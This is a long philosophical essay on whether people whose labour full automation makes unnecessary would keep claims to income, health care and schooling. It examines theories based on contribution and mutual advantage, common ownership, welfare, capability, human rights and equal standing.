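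Countries vary widely in how much they spend on public pensions. Greece and Italy spend around 16% of GDP, while Australia, Chile, Iceland, Ireland and South Korea spend less than 4%, according to the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2025). Some of the low spenders have young populations and others rely more on private pensions. The variation can't have much to do with how productive retired people are, since they are retired in all of these countries.

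One explanation is that pensioners vote, and there are too many of them for any party to ignore easily. On average, OECD countries have 33 people over 65 for every 100 aged 20 to 64, so older people make up about a quarter of adults. The OECD expects that ratio to reach 52 per 100 by 2050, which would make older people about a third of adults.

Yet governments have already decided to be less generous. The OECD projects that public pension spending in the European Union will rise only from 9.9% of GDP in 2023 to 10.9% in 2050. If the EU's population ages at about the OECD's average pace, spending per older person will fall by about 30% relative to output per person of working age. Part of that fall will come from people retiring later, and much of the rest from smaller pensions, relative to wages, for people who haven't retired yet. This pattern fits an explanation based on votes, because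 today's pensioners watch their pensions more closely than thirty-year-olds watch theirs.

Another explanation is that pensions are a form of insurance. Workers pay in and expect to draw a pension later, so they have a selfish reason to keep the system going. This can't be the whole explanation. Il Sole 24 Ore, citing OECD figures, reports that contributions leave at least a quarter of Italy's public pension spending uncovered, so general taxes or borrowing must make up the rest.

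Affection is probably another reason public pensions are popular. Most people don't want their parents to be poor, and many feel the same about other people's parents. But pensions also save adults from supporting their parents themselves, so it is hard to tell how much of that popularity comes from kindness.

These motives would not all survive full automation. Insurance funded by wages would lose its funding once few people earned wages, unless taxes on the machines' owners replaced the contributions. Affection would survive, but it would have to extend to strangers, because very few of the people who needed support would be related to those who controlled the machines.

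Votes would keep protecting people as long as governments obeyed election results. Pensioners show that people can do well from a state that doesn't need them, but they have always lived among people it did need. A government that abolished pensions today would anger pensioners and also workers the country can't run without, such as nurses, police officers and soldiers, who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Pensioners are therefore weaker evidence about a society in which the state needs nobody.

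### How strong the remaining motives would have to be

Even weak motives for generosity might be enough if supporting everyone took a small share of GDP. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite. If AI made the economy ten times as large, keeping everyone's consumption at today's level would take 7% of GDP, at today's prices. OECD countries already spend a larger share on older people.

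Kulveit and colleagues give one reason to think the real cost would be higher. Machines need land and energy, and their owners might bid up the price of both, making food and housing more expensive while entertainment and medical advice became almost free. Even if GDP grew tenfold, the share of it needed to buy a family's groceries might then not fall to a tenth of what it was.

Competition between countries is another worry. Drago and Laine argue that a state that taxed AI to give everyone an income could fall behind states that didn't. But Italy already spends at least four times as large a share of GDP on public pensions as Ireland does, and competition has not forced it to stop. The pressure would be much greater if countries were racing to build weapons, or if a small lead in AI could become permanent. A government might then consider even 7% too much, and people who had lost their economic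 value would need some other way to make the government pay.

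## Theories of justice that tie a person's claims to their contribution

People who could no longer make a government support them might still have a just claim to its support, depending on what such claims are based on. Several influential theories of justice base them at least partly on what a person contributes. Under these theories, if people stopped being useful, the moral argument for supporting them could disappear along with the economic one.

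### Mutual advantage

On the mutual advantage view, justice consists of terms that each party accepts because cooperation leaves them better off. The philosopher David Gauthier gave this view its best-known modern form in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He began from the fact that when people each pursue only their own interest, they often all end up worse off than they need to be. For example, two farmers would both save more of their crops if they helped each other with the harvest, but whoever gets help first may not help in return.

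Gauthier concluded that a self-interested person does best to become someone who keeps fair agreements. As Koons (1994) explains, this conclusion depends on people being able to tell, at least partly, what others are like. An honest farmer then looks honest more often than a cheat does, so he gets more offers of help.

To find the fair terms, Gauthier started from what each party would have without the deal and without anyone using coercion. To divide the gain from cooperating, each party first claims the most they could get, and they then settle on the division that makes the largest concession, relative to those claims, as small as possible. The blog post *Morals by Agreement (Part 4)* (2010) calls this rule minimax relative concession. If two people can divide the gain however they like, they split it equally.

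Suppose a baker can make 100 loaves a day alone and her assistant could make 20 at home. Together they make 160, which is 40 more than they would make apart. Each could claim at most all 40, so each gives up half, and the assistant ends up with 40 loaves in total. The baker then buys better and better machines:

| Baker alone | Both together | What the assistant adds | Gain over working apart | Baker gets | Assistant gets |
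|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 160 | 60 | 40 | 120 | 40 |
| 300 | 340 | 40 | 20 | 310 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1,020 | 20 | 0 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | −20, so no deal | 5,000 | 20 |

The bakery's output grows about thirtyfold while the assistant's income halves, even though nobody has cheated her. By the last row, she is back at home making her own 20 loaves, and the baker's only obligation to her is not to interfere.

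Someone too ill to bake would have got nothing even in the first row, since she has no loaves and adds none to the baker's. Gauthier accepted this. In *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, Van Schoelandt (2022) quotes a description of Gauthier's "hard line" that animals, children, severely disabled people and future generations are not parties to the agreement, because they offer able adults nothing those adults couldn't get without them. Gauthier recommended "trusting theory rather than intuition" to readers who found this intuitively wrong. In the eighteenth century, David Hume had said something similar about creatures too weak to make anyone feel their resentment. He thought people should treat them gently out of humanity, not justice.

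The assistant may not be guaranteed her 20 loaves either. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies bargaining theory to people and advanced AI, or to people and whoever controls the AI. A bargain guarantees the weaker side only what it would have if talks failed, and that can be less than it had before AI existed. If the owners of machines outbid the assistant for flour and fuel, she might make only 5 loaves at home. Gauthier ruled out coercion, but offering the miller a higher price isn't obviously coercive.

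In Mohseni's model, a stronger side that doesn't care about the weaker one will give up at most the fraction of its output that depends on the weaker side's help. Competition for that help can raise the weaker side's share only as far as this limit, which falls to zero as the dependence ends. Even if the economy grows so large that feeding everyone would be very cheap, an owner who doesn't care about other people still has no reason to feed them.

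One answer is for workers to secure a bargain early. Van Schoelandt notes that justice includes keeping contracts, so an insurance company has to pay a sick customer who will never pay another premium. Workers might trade some of their labour now for a guaranteed income later. But Gauthier's reason for keeping promises was that cheats lose future partners, which doesn't give an owner who needs no partners a reason to pay. He could reply that a person who had truly become trustworthy would pay anyway, but that is a demanding assumption for a theory meant to work for selfish people. Mohseni points out that a party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, so any guarantee would have to be binding before workers lost their leverage.

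Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, tries to show that mutual advantage can protect people who contribute nothing. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, describes Vanderschraaf's game. In each round, chance decides who produces something and who receives a share, and some recipients are helpless. A producer paired with a helpless person could keep everything. But everybody will be helpless at times, so they all do better if producers always give away half. If a producer doesn't, the others punish him by refusing to share or deal with him.

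Eriksson objects that the argument fails once people can identify those who will always be helpless, because the others would do better by sharing only among themselves. AI would make it easy to identify who will always be helpless. If a few people owned machines that could do everything, they would have little reason to expect ever to change places with everyone else.

### Reciprocity and desert

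Most people who think contribution matters are less ruthless than this. They believe that someone who benefits from other people's efforts owes them a fair return, which can be more than those people were desperate enough to accept. Stark (2009), in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, gives the example of Mary and Marty, who will share $100 if they can agree how to divide it. Mary hardly cares about the money, so she can insist on $75, and Marty needs it badly enough to accept $25. Both gain, but the division reflects only Mary's stronger bargaining position. The philosopher John Rawls denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" was a conception of justice.

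Fair reciprocity would help the baker's assistant while she still added something, but not in the last row, where she has given the baker nothing to return. In a 1990 article, Allen Buchanan contrasted "justice as reciprocity", in which only people who can contribute to cooperation have claims, with "subject-centred justice", in which claims rest on something about the person herself, such as her needs. Gauthier and the defenders of fair reciprocity disagree about the terms, but both views are forms of justice as reciprocity.

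Desert, or what a person deserves, is a closely related idea. If people deserve reward for results, the assistant deserves less each time the baker buys a better machine, even though she works as hard as before. If they deserve it for effort, she could keep her claim by coming in every morning to knead dough that nobody needs, and it would be odd to reward that.

Neither version implies that she deserves to be poor, since she lost her job to a machine and not through laziness. Desert also supports the claims of only some machine owners. An engineer who built the machines has a claim, but someone who inherited shares in them has done no more work than the assistant. Once machines do everything, desert can no longer justify one idle person having a thousand times as much as another.

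### Rawls and people who cannot contribute

Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own talents, wealth or values. He thought they would allow income inequalities only where these did the most for the worst off, a rule he called the difference principle. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) uses this principle to argue that displaced workers should benefit from AI through universal dividends, taxes on AI wealth or public ownership. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) likewise concludes that societies must rewrite the social contract once labour no longer gives people access to the economy.

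But the difference principle may not cover people who have nothing to contribute. Stark (2007) explains in *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice* that Rawls assumed all citizens were "fully cooperating members of society over a complete life." Children and pensioners count because they will contribute or already have. Adults who can never contribute do not, and Rawls left their case for later. He wrote that we obviously have a duty to all human beings "however severely handicapped," but didn't say whether it was a duty of justice. A child who grows up after full automation may never contribute either.

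Rawls also gave a more inclusive account of citizenship, in which two "moral powers" are necessary and sufficient for being an equal citizen: a sense of justice, and the ability to form and pursue a view of what makes life good. A worker who loses her job to a machine still has both. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue from this account that even an AI system without feelings could in principle become a person with valid claims on society, though they don't think current systems qualify. If AI systems ever did qualify, people would have good reason to hope that contribution didn't determine how much each citizen could claim.

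In her 2009 article, Stark reconciles the two accounts by arguing that being a person is enough for a claim to justice, while reciprocity governs only how those who cooperate divide what they produce. Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), raises a more basic objection, that the idea of a contract for mutual benefit among rough equals itself leaves out people with severe impairments. She had already argued in *Beyond the social contract* (Nussbaum, 2004) that a person's dignity doesn't depend on being productive.

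### When almost everyone stops contributing

Philosophers who wanted to keep the social contract had to include severely disabled people in it, but they were thinking of a minority supported by a working majority. Stark notes that whether someone can contribute depends on a society's technology and its willingness to accommodate people. For example, a wheelchair user can work in an office that has a lift. Full automation would instead make a healthy accountant unable to contribute, without changing anything about her.

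Lawrence Becker argued in 2005 that even a "tough crowd" of selfish bargainers would provide for disabled people, because they and those they love are likely to become ill or disabled too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) adds that such a crowd might define health narrowly, as survival and comfort. Becker's argument is strongest before people know who will own the machines, when almost anyone could still end up with nothing. Afterwards the owners could still fall ill, but they could pay for their own doctors and would no longer need insurance against ending up with nothing.

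Christie Hartley and others reply that critics have read "cooperation" too narrowly. Sean Aas, for example, counts compliance with a society's basic institutions as a contribution, and many seriously disabled people can comply. This reply is much stronger when non-contributors are the majority. A family that owns no machines still gives something to those who do by not taking their property. If 99 people in 100 respect the property of the remaining one, they can fairly ask for rules that benefit them too.

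How much people can ask for in return for following rules depends on the theory. A selfish bargainer would reward compliance only if people could otherwise cause trouble, and cheap surveillance and armed drones would reduce the reward. For a Rawlsian, people who keep fair rules have done their part whether or not anyone fears them. But an infant or a person with very severe brain damage can't comply with rules in this sense, so some people would still have no claim on this basis.

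Hartley, like Silvers and Francis in *Justice through trust* (2005), also thinks a contract can be a way to build trust instead of a bargain. Someone else can then represent a person who is unable to speak for herself. She doesn't have to be useful, so the argument holds however many people aren't, but it does require the strong to want the trust of the weak.

Stark's own solution works badly when many people can't contribute. She would keep Rawls's assumption that everyone contributes when people choose the basic principles, and drop it when they write the constitution. They would then guarantee those who can't contribute a minimum income to cover needs such as food, housing and transport. This income would be as high as possible without making the worst-off contributors worse off. Today that limit protects cleaners and care workers. Suppose instead that only one adult in a hundred still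 works, and the worst paid of them earns $500,000 a year. Taxes to support the other ninety-nine could not rise beyond the point where they made that worker worse off.

Henry Richardson would drop reciprocity from the start, so that the people choosing the principles know they might turn out to be severely disabled. His version protects non-contributors however many there are. Nussbaum replied that without reciprocity and rough equality, the theory is hardly a contract theory. That may not matter much for a displaced worker, but her protection would no longer rest on contribution.

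### Care and civic life

Some people who want to keep contribution as the basis for people's claims would count more activities as contributions. Van Schoelandt mentions domestic work, caring for relatives and volunteering, much of which is unpaid. If these count, people could keep contributing long after machines had taken over paid work, at least while others preferred human company and care.

It's unclear who owes them something in return. If two unemployed neighbours look after each other's children, each has a claim on the other, but it's hard to see how either has gained a claim on the owner of a data centre. Raising children has given employers their future workers, but full automation would end that benefit. Civic life is a better basis for a claim on owners, because honest juries and careful voters benefit them as well as everyone else.

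Making support depend on such things is also risky, because a government would have to decide who was caring enough and might cut off a depressed man who never left his flat.

A different approach treats contributing as a right rather than a condition for having other rights. *A life of one's own* (2017) argues that justice for disabled citizens includes opportunities for civic contribution. *Labor automation for fair cooperation* sets aside questions of income and examines how automation affects people's chance to contribute. Pelligra's newspaper column on the philosopher Michael Sandel, *Contributory justice and the moral account that merit does not pay*, traces this concern to a basic human desire to be needed. Such a right would entitle people to a role in society, but it wouldn't give them an income or help anyone too ill to take up the role.

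### The work that AI was built on

AI companies trained their models on text that millions of people wrote, and built their data centres in an economy that earlier workers created. Reciprocity seems to require some return for that, including to people in other countries. Eriksson cites Robert Goodin's point that people abroad often contribute to a country's wealth through chains of production.

Theories of justice as mutual advantage give this claim little support. Once a company has the text, the people who wrote it have nothing left to withhold. Even for new text, any one author is easy to replace, and Mohseni shows that when several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. To get more, authors would have to bargain together.

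Fair reciprocity better supports the case for investing in everyone, but payments based on contribution would be very uneven. Suppose a model learned from 10 trillion words and its owners set aside $100 billion a year to pay for them, or one cent a word. A novelist who had published a million words would get $10,000 a year, someone who had written 2,000 words of restaurant reviews would get $20, and a farmer who had never written anything online would get nothing.

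A pension for everyone who worked before automation would be fairer, because the farmer also helped to sustain the economy that produced AI. But a claim based on past work belongs to the people who did it. Someone born in 2050 would have to inherit it, and an only child might inherit several times as much as a child with five siblings. Reciprocity could justify generous support for the last generations of workers and still leave their grandchildren with very little.

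### Common ownership

The last way to justify people's claims is to base them on ownership rather than contribution. Thomas Paine argued in *Agrarian Justice* (1797) that the earth had originally belonged to everyone, so landowners owed the community a rent. He proposed using this rent to pay every person, rich or poor, £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50.

Ownership can give people a strong position even in a hard bargain. Suppose, in the last row of the table, that the baker's machines need a whole field of wheat to make 5,000 loaves and that her former assistant owns half of it. With only her own half, the baker could make 2,500. The assistant, baking by hand, could still make only 20. Cooperating would therefore gain them 2,480 loaves. By Gauthier's rule, the assistant gets half of that gain plus the 20 she could make alone, or 1,260 loaves altogether, without having to bake any.

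She does have to keep her half of the field. If a thousand people each owned a strip and the baker needed only some of the strips, the owners would undercut one another, as the authors did. Common ownership therefore protects people only if they manage the resource together and can enforce their claim to it.

Paine's argument would also entitle everyone only to a share of the value of natural resources, such as land, minerals and perhaps sunlight, and not to everything that machines make with them. That share could still be large if automation made land and energy scarcer relative to everything else.

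Inherited knowledge is worth far more, and nobody alive can take credit for the wheel or calculus. But knowledge is nonrival, so a company that uses calculus hasn't taken anyone's share the way someone who fences off a field has. The claim to inherited knowledge is strongest against people who shut others out of it, for example with patents. Inherited knowledge also weakens any owner's claim to have earned everything the machines produce.

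Rawls thought of the distribution of natural talents as a "common asset", and it would be strange not to say the same of the machines that replace those talents. However, *Fair Terms of Social Cooperation among Equals* (2023) treats this idea as part of fair cooperation, so it may not apply to people who no longer take part.

Unlike claims based on past work, a share in what everyone owns would pass to each new generation, including people too disabled ever to contribute. But co-owners have equal shares whatever their needs. If the dividend were $10,000 a year, a healthy man could spend it on holidays, while a woman with kidney failure would get the same amount even though her dialysis costs several times as much.

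## Grounds for protecting people that do not depend on their usefulness

The woman with kidney failure would need dialysis just as much if she had never worked and owned nothing. To explain why she should get more than an equal share, a theory has to start from what happens to her without treatment. At least four grounds do this: her welfare, what she is free to do and be, her dignity, and her standing as an equal. All of them would apply even if she contributed nothing to anyone, but they require different amounts of support and cover slightly different groups of people.

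### Welfare

The simplest ground is that suffering is bad and happiness is good, whoever experiences them. It assumes only that a life can go well or badly for the person living it, and that this gives other people a reason to help. It covers everyone who can suffer, including infants, foreigners and people too disabled to work. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total benefit, set no level at which help should stop and would keep moving resources as long as doing so did more good than harm.

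That usually favours the poor, because money does more for people who have little of it. Suppose that each doubling of income improves a life by the same amount, a common simplifying assumption. An extra $5,000 a year is then worth much less to someone who is already rich:

| Income before | Gain from an extra $5,000, in doublings |
|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 |
| $50,000 | 0.14 |
| $500,000 | 0.014 |
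| $5 million | 0.0014 |

Moving $5,000 from a machine owner with an income of $5 million to a displaced worker with an income of $5,000 therefore helps the worker about 700 times as much as it hurts the owner. That ratio doesn't depend on the worker's productivity, and it would rise to about 700,000 if AI raised the owner's income to $5 billion.

However, money doesn't always do more for people who are worse off. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) discusses an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The family could move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city, so a utilitarian would choose the suburb.

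Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child. Parfit explains this with his Priority View, that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Suppose the disabled child's well-being is 10 and the healthy child's is 40. Moving to the city would add 3 to the disabled child's well-being, while moving to the suburb would add 5 to the healthy child's. If the moral value of a life rises with the square root of well-being, the city adds 0.44 and the suburb 0.38, so the family should move to the city. If the suburb added 6 to the healthy child's well-being, the family should move there instead. The square root is only an illustration, since Parfit leaves the amount of priority to judgement.

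The Priority View is concerned with how badly off people are in absolute terms, which distinguishes it from a belief in equality. Parfit compares the worse off to people at high altitude, who find it hard to breathe whether or not anyone lives lower down. If the machine owners lost their fortunes and nobody else gained, a believer in the Priority View would see no improvement.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that what matters is whether people have enough. A review of his book *On Inequality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that "enough" means enough for a life that a person could reasonably find satisfying. Above that level, Frankfurt saw nothing wrong with inequality in itself, though he didn't oppose policies to reduce it. *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) says that his threshold varies with each person's aims and circumstances, and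 argues that his case for it has critical problems. In a very rich automated economy, giving everyone enough might take only a small share of output, and Frankfurt's view would then allow the owners to keep the rest.

If welfare matters regardless of who has it, it would also matter in machines that could be happy or suffer. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes "super-beneficiaries", beings far better than people at turning resources into well-being. A conscious program might cost less to run than a person costs to feed. It might think thousands of times faster than a person, fitting thousands of years of experience into one year. Its designers could also leave out boredom and most pain.

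Once such beings existed, simple utilitarianism would require people to hand over everything and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". It would then protect people only if they were useful, although it was supposed to protect those who aren't.

The Priority View gives people some protection, because it holds that benefits matter less when they go to someone already well off, such as a program in constant bliss. But a program about to be deleted by its owner after an hour would be among the worst off, and there could be billions like it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that such programs could quickly exhaust a universal basic income. If the government paid everyone the same, the payment would have to fall below what a person needs to live. If it paid wherever the money did the most good, it might fund a year of life for a program rather than a day for a person.

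*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* notes that the original paper seems to combine two problems. One program might have a stronger claim than one person, or many programs with ordinary claims might outnumber and outweigh people. The second is easier to prevent, by limiting how many copies anyone can make. Shulman and Bostrom think such limits could be fair, since countries would probably restrict births if people could produce a baby every few minutes.

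For the first problem, they suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and people get 0.01%. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing. People could still be extremely rich, but only if the economy grew enormously first. If it became 10,000 times as large, people's share would equal everything the world produces today. If it became only ten times as large, their share would be a thousandth of today's output, and most people would starve.

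The compromise should appeal to anyone who is unsure which moral theory is right. But a utilitarian with no doubts and complete control would take the last 0.01%, so people need some protection that doesn't depend on adding up welfare.

### Capability

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen starts from people's capabilities, which are their real freedoms to do or be things they have reason to value, such as being healthy, reading a newspaper or taking part in local politics. He assumes that these freedoms are valuable in themselves and that everyone has a claim to the important ones.

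Sen (1997), in *Human Capital and Human Capability*, distinguishes the effect of schooling on production from its effect on a person's life. If a girl learns to read and later earns more as a result, her ability to read is human capital. But even if she earned no more, she could read, argue and make better-informed choices, and other people would take her more seriously. Accounts of human capital usually leave out those benefits, while accounts of capability include them along with any increase in her wage.

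According to Sen, people's capabilities improve lives directly, raise production, and change society. Examples of social change are that educating women can lead families to divide things more fairly between men and women, and that basic education can improve public debate. Full automation would remove the benefit to production but not the other two.

Sen also cites Adam Smith's objection to David Hume that if people admired virtue only for its usefulness, they would have no better reason to praise a man than a chest of drawers. Sen accepts that people are very good at producing things, but says they are also "the end of the exercise", the reason for producing anything.

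The claim belongs to everyone, including people not yet born. In *Human Development and Economic Sustainability* (2000), Sudhir Anand and Sen defended universalism, meaning impartiality within and between generations. Someone born in 2050 would therefore have her own claim to an education, without having to inherit it.

Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities and argues that everyone should have each of them up to a threshold. Her list includes life, bodily health, thought and imagination, friendship, play, and control over one's political and material surroundings. More of one can't make up for the lack of another, so a government couldn't justify taking away people's votes by giving them better food. How much a person can claim depends on the capability and on what that person needs to reach the threshold. A wheelchair user may need much more money than her neighbour to get around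 equally well, though both may choose to stay at home.

One difficulty is deciding who should choose the list. Nussbaum is an American philosopher, and people elsewhere might put religious devotion or duty to parents above play. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen asks whether the approach needs a full list, and whether people with such different values could agree on anything universal. Nussbaum responds by keeping the items general and letting each society fill in the details. Sen would rather leave the choice to public discussion than adopt one fixed list.

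Sen leaves the list of capabilities to public discussion, but people can't take part in that discussion without some education, enough health to attend and the freedom to speak. Those capabilities have to come first, whatever else people add. If an AI company or a ruler drew up the list for an unschooled population, nobody could tell what those people would have chosen for themselves.

### Dignity and rights

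Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that everything has either a price, meaning that an equivalent can replace it, or a dignity, meaning that it has no equivalent. In Restrepo's model of full automation, the price of a scientist's work is the cost of the compute that could replace it. On Kant's view, the scientist herself has dignity, so a machine that does her job better doesn't reduce what other people owe her.

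Kant held that people can choose their own aims and act on moral principles, and that anyone who can do so has a worth that doesn't depend on what others want. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson notes that this worth doesn't depend on what the person herself wants either. A contract that makes someone a slave is therefore void even if she signed it willingly.

But Kant's argument, like the one from keeping rules, has trouble covering infants and people with very severe brain damage. Human rights treaties avoid this problem by giving rights to all human beings. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, says that all human beings are born equal in dignity and rights. It includes a right to security for people who lose their livelihood through unemployment, illness, old age or other circumstances beyond their control, and this would surely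 cover people who lose their jobs to machines.

The Declaration isn't a treaty. The United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) is, and it took effect in 1976. Its preamble derives people's rights from "the inherent dignity of the human person". Four of its articles cover much of what investing in everyone means:

| Article | Everyone's right | Some of what it requires |
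|---|---|---|
| 11 | An adequate standard of living | Enough food, clothing and housing, and continuous improvement in living conditions |
| 12 | The highest attainable standard of physical and mental health | Fewer infant deaths, control of disease, and medical care for everyone who falls ill |
| 13 | Education | Free, compulsory primary school, secondary school open to all, and university open to all on the basis of capacity |
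| 15 | A part in cultural life and the benefits of scientific progress | Steps to conserve, develop and spread science and culture |

Article 13 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights allows states to select people by ability only at university. It also gives education aims unrelated to output, including the full development of each person and effective participation in a free society.

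Article 15 gives everyone a right to benefit from inventions. If an AI system discovers a cancer drug, someone who had no part in the discovery still has a claim to benefit from it. The article also protects authors' interests in their own work, so the two rights could conflict.

The Covenant requires each state to work towards these rights "to the maximum of its available resources". A poor country can therefore move slowly, but a government whose revenue had grown tenfold would have to do much more than before. Article 6, on the right to work, would be harder to honour. It includes the opportunity to earn a living by freely chosen work, which no government could give everyone if nobody needed workers. The rights to food, health care and schooling don't depend on having a job.

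None of this guarantees that governments will comply. To supervise them, the Covenant itself requires each state to report on its progress. It has 173 parties, counting the ratifications listed in *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, a page in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The United States signed it in 1977 but has not ratified it. A separate agreement lets people complain to a United Nations committee, but only 31 states have joined it, according to Verdragenbank's *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*. The United States, China and Britain have not joined.

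Ratifying the Covenant can mean little by itself. Of the two oil states that Eibl and Hertog compared, Equatorial Guinea joined in 1987, while Oman, which did far more to keep its children alive, didn't join until 2020.

Defenders of rights can reply that a child's claim to schooling is just as strong when nobody enforces it, even though a ruler then has less reason to provide schools. Treaties also give voters, judges and foreign governments an agreed standard to cite. But that standard helps only where somebody has the power to act on it, and AI could reduce the number of people who have that power.

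### Equal standing

In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) argues that equality is mainly about how people treat one another. She starts from the premise that everyone has equal moral worth. In her view, a democratic state is its citizens acting together, so they owe one another the conditions for living as equals. Equals don't have to beg or flatter to be heard, and nobody can exploit them, shut them out of public life or order them around.

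Anderson criticised philosophers who thought justice should compensate people for bad luck, including having few talents. Suppose a government sends an accountant a monthly payment because machines have made her abilities worthless. The money helps, but the reason for it is insulting. Anderson would have the state pay her because she is an equal citizen and needs an income to live as one.

This also specifies more definitely which capabilities people owe one another. They are the ones a person needs to escape oppression and take part in society as an equal. That includes food, medical care, education, a vote, and being able to appear in public without shame, but not free card lessons or holidays in Tahiti.

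Everyone must have the same amount of some things, such as votes, but they need only enough of most others. Anderson thinks an American needs to be able to read English but not obscure literary theory. How much is enough depends on the society, so if most people came to rely on AI to deal with courts and banks, someone without it might no longer be able to stand as an equal.

The guarantee lasts for life and doesn't depend on good behaviour, apart from obeying the law. A smoker with lung cancer still gets treatment, though the state can tax cigarettes to pay for it. Even criminals keep their right to food, shelter and medical care.

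Anderson's theory does give contribution some role. Normally, people who can work and can find a job have to work for their income. If there were no jobs, nobody could meet that condition, so people would have to receive an income without working. Anderson rejects the idea that citizens owe anyone the freedom to spend life on the beach, but she was writing about an economy in which somebody else would have to do that person's share of the work.

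Her argument for narrowing pay gaps would not hold under full automation. She points out that executives could not make so many deals if they had to answer their own phones, so they owe part of their success to lower-paid staff. Once machines answered the phones, the executives would owe the former staff nothing for that help. But the staff would still be citizens, and they would still have a claim to an income, schooling and a vote.

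Anderson's theory does not fully cover everyone. Pomona College's course notes, *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160*, discuss what it implies for people who couldn't live as social equals even with medical care, such as some people with terminal illnesses. The notes suggest accepting that there are also humanitarian reasons to care for them. Anderson relies on humanitarian duties for foreigners too. She adds that people everywhere owe one another something as fellow workers in a global economy, but automation would end that connection.

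It is also hard to see how people could be equals if they depended on the owners of AI for everything. If one family owned all the machines that produced a town's food and power, few residents would criticise the family in public, and fewer would vote against its wishes, even if it were generous and had never cut anyone off. Anderson thinks extreme inequality of property can leave people "at the mercy of others" and be as repressive as a dictatorship.

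Anderson's discussion of carers suggests an answer. A woman who stays at home to look after her children depends on her husband's pay. Anderson argues that the wife is entitled to enough of his income that he can't dominate her, not that she must get a job. Likewise, people could depend on machines they don't own and still be equals if they had a right to part of the output and the owners couldn't take it away.

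That answer works only while someone can enforce the right against the owners. Anderson accepts large differences in income as long as money can't easily buy political influence or social rank. People who owned the systems that inform voters and guard the streets could turn wealth into power in many ways, so equal standing may require limiting what they control as well as taxing their income.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds had equal votes and could copy themselves freely, they would soon outvote everyone else. One of their suggestions is that a mind that copies itself should have to share a single vote with its copies.

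### A well-fed population with nothing else

Imagine a country where machines do all the work and a small group owns the machines and runs the government. Nobody else has a job or any say in decisions, but they all get good food, a warm home, a doctor and endless entertainment. There are no schools, and children learn to talk but not to read. Suppose also that the owners are kind and always will be.

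The example is not far-fetched. Endrikat saw signs of a similar pattern in the budgets of autocracies that depend on natural resources. The four grounds give different verdicts on each thing the population lacks:

| Ground | No schooling | No influence | No work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Wrong only if lives go worse | Wrong only if lives go worse | Wrong only if lives go worse |
| Capability | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong if people have no other worthwhile things to do |
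| Dignity and rights | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong if the state could provide it |
| Equal standing | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong if others still work |

If welfare means pleasure, nothing is wrong with these people's lives as long as they enjoy themselves. If it means getting what they want, there may still be nothing wrong, because people who have never heard of algebra or elections may not want them. This is one reason to doubt that happiness or satisfied desires measure how well people are doing. ODI, a British think tank on international development, describes Sen's wide-ranging criticism of such measures. Frankfurt could ask whether it is reasonable for these people to be satisfied, but he would need another standard to answer.

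On some theories of welfare, knowledge and achievement are also good for people whether or not they enjoy them, so the lack of schools would be bad for them. Even someone who thinks only pleasure is good for people could object if the owners were much richer than everyone else and could make people happier by sharing more. In real life, he would also have reason to worry that people with no influence have no protection if the owners' children turn out to be less kind.

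On the capability view, the arrangement is wrong even if the kindness lasts. Nobody outside the ruling group can read a book, check what the government tells them or choose a different way to live, and more entertainment doesn't make up for that. Having no jobs matters less if people can still build things, look after one another and get good at something difficult. But without schooling, they couldn't do many of those things either.

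Under the Covenant, the government would satisfy much of Article 11 and violate Article 13. The Universal Declaration separately gives everyone a right to take part in government. Kant's objection would be slightly different from his usual one, because the owners aren't using these people for anything. The owners treat them like well-loved pets, looking after their bodies and deciding everything else for them, although the people can decide for themselves.

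Anderson's objection is strongest against the lack of influence, because the owners never have to justify a decision to anyone else or listen to a reply. Schooling matters because people need it to argue back. She calls unemployment insurance "a poor substitute for work" because taking part in production is so important to equal standing. That is true where most adults have jobs and those without them lose respect. But if even the owners had stopped working, being unemployed would no longer mark anyone as inferior.

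A past vote by the population would not justify all this. On Anderson's view, an adult has the right not to vote or read, since the state guarantees the opportunity and not the result. But she can't permanently give up her freedom, and she certainly can't give up her children's. A child who grew up without learning to read never agreed to it and would find it hard to object.

### Where the grounds agree

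All four grounds would require food, shelter and medical care for people whose work nobody needs. They therefore cover the health and security of adults, where the instrumental case was weakest even before AI. The retired bus driver should get his new hip because he is in pain, because he wants to walk to the shops, because he has a right to health care, and because a man who can't leave his flat can't easily take part in public life. These reasons apply even if he produces nothing and has no children who might.

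These grounds don't all give the driver the same priority. Parfit points out that priority could go to people who are worst off now or to those whose whole lives have gone worst. If the driver has had seventy good years, the second view would give a sick child much higher priority than him. The Covenant doesn't rank their claims, but it singles out children for special protection.

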